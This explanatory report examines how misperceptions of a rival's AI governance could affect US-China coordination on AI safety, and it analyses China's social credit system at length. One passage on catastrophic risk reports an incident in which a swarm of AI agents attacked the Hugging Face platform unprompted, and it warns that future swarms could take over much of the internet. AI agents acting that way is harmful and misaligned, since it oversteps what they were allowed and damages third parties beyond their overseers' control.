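# How misperceptions of rivals' AI governance affect international safety coordination

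## What counts as a misperception, and why it could matter for AI safety

Many people in Europe and North America wrongly believe that the Chinese government gives every citizen a single "social credit" score, which rises with good behaviour, falls with bad, and decides what the person may do. According to researchers who study the system, courts, ministries and cities keep separate registers, blacklists, reward lists and ratings, which record whether firms and people obey laws and court orders. Nobody combines these records into one score per citizen, and much of the activity serves to enforce business law and court judgments.

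If outsiders could be this wrong about social credit, they may also be wrong about how China governs artificial intelligence, and Chinese officials may be wrong about the United States. The two countries make the world's most capable AI models, so such errors could make it harder for them to agree on safety measures and to check that each side keeps its word. The errors could also make little difference, because two governments can understand each other very well and still refuse to cooperate.

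### Error, doubt and disagreement

A misperception is a belief about another state that the available evidence does not support, whether too negative or too positive. For example, an American official might assume that Chinese AI companies face no rules, or read a Chinese ethics code and assume that every company follows it.

Whether a belief counts as a misperception depends on the evidence at the time, so a reasonable belief can become a misperception as the facts change. For example, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the Western picture of lax Chinese privacy controls may be out of date. It notes that China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing to meet privacy standards, though real differences in privacy law and norms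 remain.

Uncertainty differs from misperception. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a Chinese ministry or an American AI laboratory. Someone who doesn't know whether officials enforce a rule makes a mistake only by answering confidently instead of admitting that they don't know.

Some disputes come from conflicting interests rather than misperceptions. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. China called the charge groundless. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up in AI. Better information would not end this conflict, because the US wants to keep its lead and China wants to close the gap.

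Governments sometimes deliberately call a rival's policy a misunderstanding, which lets them avoid arguing about the policy itself. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* reports that in 2023 the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi told the US Secretary of State that Washington's "wrong perception" of China was the root of their tensions, and in the same meeting demanded that the United States stop "suppressing" Chinese technology.

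Values can differ too. A Chinese and an American observer may describe a censorship rule in the same way but disagree about whether it is right. Beliefs about a rival's values can also be misperceptions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements exist about the relationship between the individual and the state, and about how closely civilian, private and military work should mix. But they warn that people often assert such differences in very broad terms and without evidence.

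### Three things to get wrong about a rival

An observer can be wrong about which rules exist, about how centrally and effectively officials apply them, or about what the rival intends.

Some misperceptions are errors about which rules exist, such as the belief, which Gabbott calls false, that Chinese technology companies work in a regulatory vacuum. Chinese observers make similar errors. At a July 2019 workshop that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues drew on, several Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to equate the West with the United States and so miss how much European privacy law differs from American law.

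The imagined citizen score is mostly an error about how policy is applied. The blacklists are real, but the popular picture adds a central system that runs them all. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite scholars who describe a web of separate platforms with room for different interpretations, in which most of the actual scores come from financial institutions. The same kind of error can make governance look better than it is, when people assume that a written commitment is followed in practice. The *Beijing AI Principles* of 2019 include respect for human privacy, dignity and freedom, but Gabbott notes that China's use of surveillance against minorities falls far short of that commitment.

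Intentions are the hardest of the three to establish. In 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI, and a widely read English translation gave its goal for 2030 as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that year that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer the translation "a primary AI innovation center", which suggests leadership without dominance. They concede that the change in wording is in one sense small. They base the softer reading on comments from participants in their workshop and from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, who had an obvious interest in it. Schmidt's claim went further than the text supports, but the text doesn't prove that China's aims were modest.

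How a misperception could be corrected depends on the kind of error. A good translation can show that a rule exists. Finding out whether officials apply it takes fieldwork, court records or enforcement data. A government has reasons to hide its intentions, and they can change after the research is finished.

### Catastrophic risk, coordination and verification

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, names loss of control over AI systems and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main dangers. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform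 Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

States have two main reasons to coordinate on such risks. The harm crosses borders, so one country's precautions do not protect it from another country's accident. Competition also discourages precaution. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn that rivals could underinvest in safety when each fears falling behind. They give the example of automated weapons, which may offer each state an advantage, but if every state has them, a crisis could escalate faster than people can judge what is happening.

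Any agreement to hold back raises the question of cheating. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Within a single country this can be fairly simple. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company with roughly an employee's access, confirm that the company follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Between rival states, the same arrangement would require each state to let an adversary's inspectors near some of its most valuable secrets.

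### The chain from portrayal to coordination

The argument that misperception damages AI safety rests on three claims: that portrayals of a rival, such as news stories, speeches or translations, shape what people believe; that these beliefs shape policy; and that the policy makes coordination easier or harder. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the others are true.

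*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, is a useful starting point for the link from portrayal to belief. It objects to Amodei's language about China and cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary raised public resistance to cooperating against a common threat. The letter acknowledges that this evidence is limited because the study dealt with the public, while leaders do the negotiating.

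Beliefs about China have entered American policy arguments. Gabbott recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told a Senate hearing in 2018 that some privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. An executive of the US Chamber of Commerce later used the same reasoning against White House privacy guidelines. Both arguments are much stronger if Chinese companies have no privacy rules to follow. These examples don't show that legislators believed this, or that they would have passed stricter laws if they had known better. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a broader belief, common among US policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, wins the whole contest. To people who believe this, sharing safety research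 with China looks like helping the other side win.

Rivals also interpret policy and rhetoric through their own suspicions. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). This reading is partly accurate, since Amodei does want to stop the sale of advanced chips to China. But the inference that his concern about safety is a pretext is unsupported, because most of what he proposes would bind American companies, including his own.

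Causation may also run in the other direction, from the policy people want to how they portray a rival. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that the real race is between American technology companies, and that talk of staying ahead of China serves to justify moving faster than would be ideal. If companies and officials portray China this way because it suits a policy they already want, correcting the portrayal will not change the policy much.

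### Whether distrust is a mistake

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues make the fullest case that it often is, arguing that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust between cultures, relative to fundamental disagreements, "than is often supposed". Social credit is one of their main examples. Western writers had presented it as Orwellian control and proof of profoundly different values, while Chinese and Western scholars were describing scattered platforms and measures against fraud and local corruption. They still expect "genuine reasons for concern" about the system, but argue that a clearer picture would let the two sides discuss those concerns more productively.

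The second part of their argument does not depend on anyone being mistaken. People who disagree about principles can still agree on a particular rule, each for their own reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Critics reply that such rules may have too little substance to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm with several independent justifications is stronger than a norm with one. Their example of practical agreement without shared ethics is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, an awkward choice because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Their better precedent is the community of arms control experts that helped to shape cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

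The paper's evidence comes from a review of other people's research and the discussions at one workshop. It establishes that misunderstandings exist on both sides, but it does not measure how much of the mistrust they cause or trace any failed negotiation to one of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues leave the effects of power and political tension largely to later research. They wrote mainly about ethics and regulation in general, and they discuss more powerful future systems only briefly near the end. At the time, most experts thought such systems were decades away.

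Amodei, by contrast, assumes that the distrust is well founded. He wants the United States and other democracies to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", but he opposes American companies slowing down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. As quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks (the risks of AI that does not do what its makers intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". If those projects avoided such risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

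Misperception affects these reasons differently. Amodei could be factually wrong about what Chinese developers do about alignment. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China do not care about the problem, and disputes that American companies are preventing it carefully. The military reason would still apply even with a perfect understanding of Chinese AI rules, because a government can regulate its companies well and still use what they build against its rivals. Bauschard agrees that democracies need strong AI for their own defence, but challenges the military reason by asking what exactly a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, before a better model became military domination. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think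 it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about a large lead. In a policy paper on where the competition might stand in 2028, the company argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei sees some room for agreement in the meantime. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety alongside continued export controls, and welcomed a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents.

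On a third view, neither side needs to settle how trustworthy the other is, because good verification can substitute for trust. Beall (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, called for commercial and military competition with China but also for a narrow dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With appropriate verification, Beall said, "then maybe there could be a deal". If this is right, a pessimistic view of Chinese intentions is a reason to demand more inspection but need not prevent an agreement.

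Two analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed disagree about how much trust the proposed incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, requires. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that the two governments need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, without first establishing strategic trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". They may both be right, but about different measures. A warning line requires little of either government, whereas a limit on AI development would require each to open its laboratories and data centres to the other's inspectors. Beliefs about the rival would matter for those inspections, because negotiators choosing which sites and records to inspect need a fairly accurate idea of who in the other country builds frontier AI and who has authority over them.

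## What documents and fieldwork show about Chinese social credit

The social credit system began as a response to business fraud. In 1999 Huang Wenyun, who sold educational toys in Shenzhen, wrote to China's premier, Zhu Rongji, because cheap copies were reducing her profits. She had toured eight American cities, talked to business experts there and concluded that China needed a credit rating system. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, Zhu approved, and Huang paid for a research group to develop the idea. In 2002 the government announced that it would build a social credit system.

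The name "social credit" can mislead English speakers. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces the word "social" to 2002, when officials renamed a planned "national credit system" to stress that society, rather than the government, would build it. The word did not refer to how people behave towards friends and neighbours.

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the years up to 2020 that made social credit a general tool for enforcing the law. *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, by Vincent Brussee, explains that officials wanted such a tool because existing laws on food safety, unpaid wages and workplace accidents were weakly enforced, and an offender could move to the next province and start again. Under the new system, agencies would share their records and punish offenders together.

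The plan left the details to ministries and cities, which interpreted it very differently. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), by the German think tank MERICS, draws on 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, and about 1,000 more from cities. MERICS found 47 institutions shaping the system, some with conflicting aims, and no clear definition of "credit". Local officials were confused too. When other researchers asked some of them in 2019 what the system was, the reply was "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?"

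Documents like these show only what officials announced, so MERICS also compiled blacklist data to see what they did. The data came from 28 model cities, which the central government had picked in 2018 and 2019 as test beds for the rest of the country.

### Blacklists, red lists and joint punishment

A blacklist is a public list of serious offenders that a court or agency keeps for its own field. Yinchuan Municipal Government's *Summary of Lists of Seriously Untrustworthy Entities*, a table that comes from the national rules of 2024, shows how varied these lists are. Courts list people and firms that defy judgments, finance departments list suppliers who break procurement law, labour departments list employers who withhold migrant workers' wages, and conscription offices list people who refuse to serve. Each list has its own legal basis and criteria.

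Red lists name people and firms that officials want to reward, and their criteria are much looser than those for blacklists. Zhengzhou put every hospital assigned to treat Covid-19 patients on a red list, rewarding them for following government orders. Wuhan officials said they had rewarded 240,000 citizens.

*Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann et al., 2019) analysed 194,829 behaviour records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports from Credit China, the national site. Most blacklist entries explained in detail what someone had done to be penalised. Red list entries were explained less clearly, so a reader could learn what to avoid more easily than what to imitate. The study covers only what officials chose to put online.

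Blacklists get their force from joint punishment. An offender used to face only the agency or court that had caught it. Now, when one agency blacklists a firm, others may refuse it subsidies, tax breaks, public contracts or permission to issue bonds. The official motto is that anyone who proves untrustworthy once should face restrictions everywhere.

In practice, offenders often don't face the restrictions everywhere, because agencies share little data. MERICS cites an estimate that only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various specialised blacklists reached the central databases. One foreign company had a serious offence on one official platform and a clean record on another. Some model cities uploaded their data as spreadsheets, or even as pictures of spreadsheets.

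The cities also exaggerated how much data they had. By mid-2020 the 28 cities claimed to hold 10 billion pieces of data, more than 70 for each resident, but MERICS counted at most one or two per resident that had anything to do with credit. Brussee points out that large numbers help local officials win promotion. In Anqing, which reported that almost 400 departments were contributing, a single department supplied 90 percent of the uploads. Anyone who took the official claims at face value would have greatly overestimated the system's power, an error that Chinese propaganda encouraged.

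### A firm that ignores a court order

The judgment defaulter list, which the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013, is the largest and most effective blacklist. Suppose, for example, that a furniture maker owes a timber supplier 400,000 yuan (very roughly $55,000). The supplier sues and wins, but the furniture maker doesn't pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment.

The court first looks for the defaulter's money. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts now work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the civil aviation authority, to find defaulters and their assets.

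If the firm can pay and refuses, the court has to list it, under the Supreme People's Court's *Provisions on Publishing the List of Judgment Defaulters* (2017). The court must also list a debtor who has not paid and who does any of the following:

- obstructs enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats
- hides or transfers property, or stages a sham lawsuit, to avoid paying
- breaks the rules on reporting assets
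- breaks a court order that limits spending
- abandons a settlement without good reason.

The court may not list the furniture maker merely for not paying if the firm has put up enough security, or if the court has already frozen enough of its property to cover the debt. A firm that has run out of money does not belong on the list either. According to GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*, the Supreme People's Court has published model cases to help judges tell debtors who won't pay from those who can't. This suggests that some judges had been confusing them.

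Once the court lists the firm, anyone can look it up online. The restrictions also apply to its legal representative, the person registered to act for the company. Otherwise the owner could close the firm and open another. The court publishes the representative's name and part of the identity card number. Airlines and railways refuse to sell that person plane or high-speed rail tickets, and luxury purchases are also banned. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) reports that people on the list also may not serve as company executives or legal representatives.

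These restrictions can be a serious burden. Dai's *Life as one of China's 13 million 'deadbeats' means slow trains* describes David Kong, a man on the list, who spent more than 30 hours on a slow train to Chongqing for business. The flight would have taken about three hours. The restrictions can also be far out of proportion to the debt. One person could not leave the country because of an unpaid debt of 593.55 yuan, less than $100. The same list includes firms that have defaulted on loans of more than a billion yuan.

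The court may delete the furniture maker's entry early if the firm pays. Otherwise, an entry for obstruction, hidden assets or the other kinds of misconduct above lasts two years, and the court can add one to three more if the debtor used serious violence or threats or committed several offences. The firm must apply to the court for removal, because whoever made an entry decides whether to remove it. The entry must then come off the Credit China website within three working days of the court's notice, but copies may survive elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Cologne note that authorities may display blacklisted people's names in public places and that screenshots of entries spread on social media.

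A debtor who evades the restrictions can go to prison. A debtor surnamed Gu, in Jiangsu province, took 25 trips abroad despite the restrictions and, knowing his own account was frozen, moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court convicted him. According to Cao, Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible in 2025 for refusing to comply with rulings.

The court's figures on the size of the list are easy to misread because some are running totals that include people who have since left it. Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) gives such a total. The number on the list at any one time is lower. The Asia Business Daily's *China's 8.54 Million Credit Defaulters Hit Pandemic High Amid Household Debt Crisis* reports 5.7 million in early 2020 and 8.54 million in late 2023.

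The list has begun to shrink. In 2024 courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4 percent fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million, according to court data republished by Webull, a stockbroker. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) describes this as the first decline in ten years, and the number fell again in 2025. The court attributes the decline to people obeying more of its rulings, but judges may also be listing fewer debtors who can't pay.

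The courts also credit the list with recovering 17.08 billion yuan from defaulters. The list probably makes people pay, since someone who needs to fly for work has a reason to settle. But the figure does not show how much of that money the debtors would have paid anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones.

### Ratings for companies

Rating schemes grade every company in a field, not only the offenders that a blacklist covers, mainly to decide which ones to inspect. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees businesses, has been building an index that combines how likely a company is to break the rules with how much harm it would do. A classical music company poses little risk even if it ignores every regulation, but a small lapse at a medicine factory could be disastrous. A bad result leads to more inspections but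 no formal punishment.

Some local trials used poor measures of risk. According to The China Story, officials in some places counted social media comments about a company, which a competitor could easily fake. Others treated a young legal representative as a warning sign.

Ratings also often fail to separate good companies from bad ones. In Zhejiang province, which has one of the most advanced schemes, 90 percent of the 531 listed companies rated received a good or excellent score, and only six did poorly. The political scientist Genia Kostka told The Wire China that officials had put a great deal of work into a scheme that only confirmed what they already knew. Brussee notes in *China's social credit score* that Alibaba had the highest possible score while regulators were punishing it for monopolistic behaviour.

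Lin and Milhaupt (2023), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, analyzed the Zhejiang scores and found that politically connected companies scored higher. The difference came from a "social responsibility" category, which gives points for government awards and for contributions the authorities approve of. So a score that officials present as a measure of legal compliance partly rewards closeness to the state. The result comes from one province and may not hold elsewhere.

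The central government now wants to bring these ratings together. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) provides for grades from A to D and at least one evaluation a year. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, will assess each company's overall record, and other agencies will use the result in ratings for their own industries. A company with an overall D cannot receive an A from any of these agencies. By the end of 2026, agencies must also review and clean up local schemes that do not follow the national rules.

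China's stated aim is "a unified comprehensive evaluation system" for every kind of enterprise. The plan is not finished, and separate ratings continue. For example, China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) reports the tax authority's own annual results. But anyone who corrects the myth of the citizen score by saying that China has no unified ratings at all will soon be wrong about companies.

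### Rongcheng's points and Alibaba's Sesame Credit

The idea of the citizen score has some basis in fact. In 2014 Rongcheng, a coastal town in Shandong province, began to give each of its 738,000 residents a score and a grade. Officials used 391 indicators, drawing on data from dozens of departments and volunteers' handwritten notes. By 2019 a resident lost 5 points for jaywalking, 10 for an extravagant wedding, and 50 for bribing an official to get a permit or spreading negative information on WeChat, the messaging app. Donating blood earned points. Residents with high grades got better treatment in public services, and those with low grades could lose their subsidies.

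One town did much of what people abroad imagined all of China was doing, although volunteers with clipboards did a lot of the work that outsiders attributed to artificial intelligence. Other cities had similar ideas. Brussee reports that Suining deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and that Suzhou planned to penalise people who cheated in online games but never did.

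Rongcheng was unusual even at the height of the experiments. Kostka studied 62 pilot projects and found that by 2022 only half were developed enough to track individuals as well as companies. She thinks many local governments set up schemes mainly to show their superiors that they were doing something. Liu Chuncheng, a sociologist, told The Wire China that most local systems failed because departments would not or could not share their data.

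Chinese lawyers and policymakers objected to Rongcheng's scheme because it punished people for things that were not illegal. In 2019 the NDRC told cities they could use points for rewards but not for penalties. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and dropped the penalties. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

The surviving city schemes resemble airline loyalty programmes, and few people use them. MERICS found that about 15 percent of residents in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu. Each city calculates scores differently, and few accept scores from other cities. Current priorities are more mundane. Suzhou Municipal Government's *Key Points for Building the Social Credit System in 2026* (2026) begins with implementing national rules, including one that lets a credit report replace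 the certificates people need to prove they have no record of violations.

Sesame Credit is the other main source of the myth. Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, launched it in 2015 to judge whether people without credit cards or bank loans were creditworthy. It gave users a three-digit score based partly on their shopping, and one executive suggested that someone who bought nappies might seem more trustworthy than someone who bought beer. Five percent of the score depended on the scores of the user's contacts.

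But Sesame Credit was a company's product, not part of the government's system. In 2017 the central bank refused it an official credit licence, partly because Alibaba was assessing customers' credit while also lending to them, handling their payments and running the marketplace where they shopped. It still exists, and using it is optional.

### Whether the system is mostly about companies

People who correct the myth often say that social credit is mostly about companies. Whether this is true depends on what one counts.

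China's social credit system covers companies, individuals, social organisations and government bodies, though not Communist Party organisations. MERICS concluded from its collection of policy documents that companies were the main target. Most of the rules on ratings, inspections and market access make sense only for businesses.

The claim also fits what most cities do, though Rongcheng is the obvious exception. Brussee writes that the 28 model cities mainly target companies, and Kostka found that half the pilots could not yet track individuals.

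The claim is false, however, when measured by number of entries. Just over 700,000 people and companies were on blacklists in the 28 cities, equal to about 0.5 percent of the cities' population. Depending on the city, 70 to 90 percent of the entries were for ignored court orders. Brussee puts the national share at about 75 percent. Most judgment defaulters seem to be individuals rather than companies. The China Story reports that the court's list includes approximately nine million citizens, or about 0.6 percent of China's population.

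The nine million figure is at best an approximate count of individuals, because some reports describe everyone on the list as an individual, while others apply similar totals to "individuals and companies". The categories also overlap, since a company's legal representative can face restrictions because of the company's debts, and some people on the list may owe money from a failed business.

Companies are still more likely than people to be blacklisted. About 1.1 percent of companies nationwide were on a blacklist in 2019, roughly twice the combined rate for people and companies in the model cities. People make up most of the blacklists because they far outnumber companies. Social credit deals mostly with debts and business offences, and most of those blacklisted are people who have not obeyed a court.

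### What Chinese citizens think of it

Surveys in China have found strong support for social credit. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed 2,209 internet users and found that about 80 percent approved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved the most, although they might have been expected to worry most about privacy. Kostka attributes this to their seeing the system as a source of benefits and a way to make people deal honestly.

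But many respondents did not know that government schemes existed where they lived, and Kostka also asked about commercial schemes such as Sesame Credit. People who approve of a shopping perk may not approve of a travel ban. Respondents in an authoritarian country may also hesitate to criticise a government policy, even in an anonymous survey.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested how much support for social credit depends on what people know about it. In an experiment with 750 university students in three regions, support fell significantly among those told that the government could use the system for repression. Telling students that it helps to keep social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about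 social credit from state media supported it more.

The experiment suggests that some of the approval depends on people not knowing about the system's repressive uses. But students are not typical of the population, and the study measured their opinions just after they had read the information, so the effect might fade. Approval also does not necessarily mean that people are comfortable with the system. In a Chinese newspaper survey cited by MERICS, 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

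### The law since 2020

During the Covid-19 pandemic, cities used social credit to enforce various emergency rules. Some blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Hangzhou proposed a health score that would deduct 1.5 points for drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol and add one for a good night's sleep, but withdrew the idea after four days of public anger. Wang Lu, a former central bank official, complained that local officials were using personal credit to deal with every problem they had.

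In December 2020 the State Council responded with new limits. Cities may now blacklist people only for serious violations of the law, and every penalty needs a legal basis. The central government has since issued national lists of what officials may record and how they may punish. The NDRC's *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) has 13 categories of information, and agencies may not add anything else to a credit record unless a law or central policy allows it. Its *National Basic List of Penalties for Untrustworthiness* (2025) has 14 kinds of penalty. The NDRC's 2026 versions kept both totals, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

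The list of penalties limits what officials can do, but it also confirms that harsh measures are legal, including restrictions on spending, leaving the country, holding certain jobs and going to school.

In March 2025, the central office of the Communist Party and the office of the State Council jointly issued guidelines for the next stage of the social credit system, with 23 measures that the State Council presented as a way to build a unified national market. The full text, which Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2026) sent to its local departments, has separate rules for individuals. Local governments may still evaluate people, but only to guide rewards, and they may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any penalty that reduces someone's rights must now be based on a law or regulation, no longer just a policy document.

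China's leaders have dropped the idea of punishing people for low scores, but other parts of the guidelines extend the system. They call for new blacklists of serious offenders in real estate, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. They also call for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and people who run their own news and opinion accounts.

It has become easier to clear a record. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's guide, explains the credit-repair rules that took effect on 1 April 2026:

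| Type of record | Examples | How long it stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | warning, small fine | up to 3 months |
| General | large fine, confiscated profits | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | revoked licence, forced closure, blacklisting | 1 to 3 years |

A company can apply to have a record removed after the minimum period for that type of record, if it has corrected the problem and paid what it owes. It must receive an answer from the Credit China website within ten working days, or twenty in complex cases. At the end of the maximum period, the record comes down automatically. A company that lies in its application gets a new record that stays up for three years.

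China still has no national law on social credit. The NDRC and the central bank published *The Law on Developing the Social Credit System (Draft for Public Comment)* in 2022, but NPC Observer's legislation tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026), still listed it as not enacted in January. The draft shows why agreement has been difficult. It defines untrustworthiness as breaches of integrity that state bodies have lawfully identified, so those bodies decide what counts. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, called it a "Franken-Law" because it stitched together subjects that had little in common.

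### What correcting the myth can hide

The strongest objection to debunking the citizen score is that people who learn it is a myth may wrongly conclude that the coercion is a myth too.

The travel bans are real and central to social credit. By July 2019 they had stopped defaulters from buying about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua. Most of the people affected had ignored a court ruling, which courts in many countries punish. But few people would think it fair to ban someone from flying over a debt of less than $100. MERICS also describes public schools that turned away children because their parents were on the list of defaulters.

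Officials have also used blacklists to punish speech. Anqing, one of the model cities, put a resident on its social credit blacklist for "causing panic" after the person posted a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. The post had nothing to do with debt or business. Chinese news outlets criticised several such decisions as arbitrary.

The 2020 limits make it harder to justify blacklisting someone over a post, but do not rule it out. The system enforces Chinese law, which includes censorship. If a post is illegal and the authorities consider the offence serious, a blacklisting could meet every requirement. The new attention to livestreamers and online commentators gives officials more opportunities to do this.

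In 2020, parents in Inner Mongolia took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin, and officials threatened to blacklist them. This too was an abuse of social credit, because officials used the threat to stop a political protest. MERICS and Brussee both report the threats, but neither reports how many parents officials blacklisted. A threat can work without being carried out, so a count of blacklist entries would miss this kind of coercion.

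Surveillance in Xinjiang is separate from social credit. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which MERICS groups with other security programmes such as Skynet and Sharp Eyes. These programmes are more secretive and much more intrusive than social credit, and they face fewer legal limits. Brussee argues that Beijing has little reason to score 1.4 billion mostly obedient people when it already has covert tools for suppressing those it considers dangerous. The facts about social credit are therefore no reason to worry less about Xinjiang. People who believe in the citizen score are mistaken about the programme involved, but they are right that the Chinese state watches and represses many of its people.

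Social credit is not completely separate from China's other monitoring programmes. According to MERICS, it can draw on them to find people who break rules, and Chinese technology companies advertise their ability to connect data across all of these systems. *From Datafication to Data State (2021)* treats social credit as part of a "data state", in which the government uses data to monitor, evaluate and control everyone. That describes the government's ambitions better than its performance so far, since many of the records were still in spreadsheets. It could become more accurate if agencies learn to share data.

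Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, agrees that the usual picture of social credit is wrong but worries about what could restrain the system. China has no independent courts to check the police and no free press to expose abuses. Chinese lawyers and state newspapers did help end the point penalties, so criticism can work when the leadership is willing to listen. The options are weaker in individual cases. Under the 2026 plan, a company that disputes its grade must complain to the department that gave it.

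## How Western media and politicians described social credit

The story that China gives each citizen a single score took shape between 2014, when the Chinese government published its plan for social credit, and October 2018, when US Vice President Mike Pence told it in a speech. Journalists and politicians merged a national plan, a company's credit score, some city experiments and the courts' travel bans, all of them real, into one imaginary system.

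### From the 2014 plan to a score for everyone

The plan was easy to misread because it covered so much, including food safety, charity fraud, government transparency and the enforcement of court judgments. In a 2018 interview with China Law & Policy, *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?*, Daum said that when he copied out only the tasks assigned to officials, the list ran to 11 pages. According to Brussee, the system's main blueprints did not mention large-scale scoring of individuals.

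In late 2016, the State Council wrote that it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". Foreign reporters therefore had some reason to think that China was considering personal scores. But they were wrong to describe this as a decision to rate 1.4 billion people, because officials had only agreed to explore the idea.

China's central bank authorised eight companies, including the social media company Tencent and the Alibaba affiliate that ran Sesame Credit, to try assessing borrowers using data they already held. Daum (2018) explains in *Social credit overview* that journalists often mistook these trials for tests of a government system, and so presented Alibaba's interest in its customers' shopping as state policy. Daum recalled a Wired article warning that a three-digit score could determine a person's place in society, but that kind of score came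 from Sesame Credit, and the national government had none.

Even reporters trying to correct the story repeated parts of it. In August 2017 TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, objected that credit scoring in China was "not a single system, but many". It quoted Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who thought the biggest misconception was that an all-seeing central apparatus worked evenly across the country. But in the same article TechNode wrote that the government aimed to give every citizen a rating and that Sesame Credit was the biggest social credit pilot. It also had to correct a statement that a low Sesame score could affect someone's loans or refunds.

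By then people were already comparing social credit to *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong. In its 2016 episode "Nosedive", people rate each other on their phones after every encounter, and the main character cannot get a seat on a plane because her rating has dropped. Chinese courts do stop people from flying, which made the comparison seem apt, but they do it to people who have ignored a judgment. Daum had to ask his listeners to put aside the idea that Chinese citizens rate each other.

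### Mike Pence's speech

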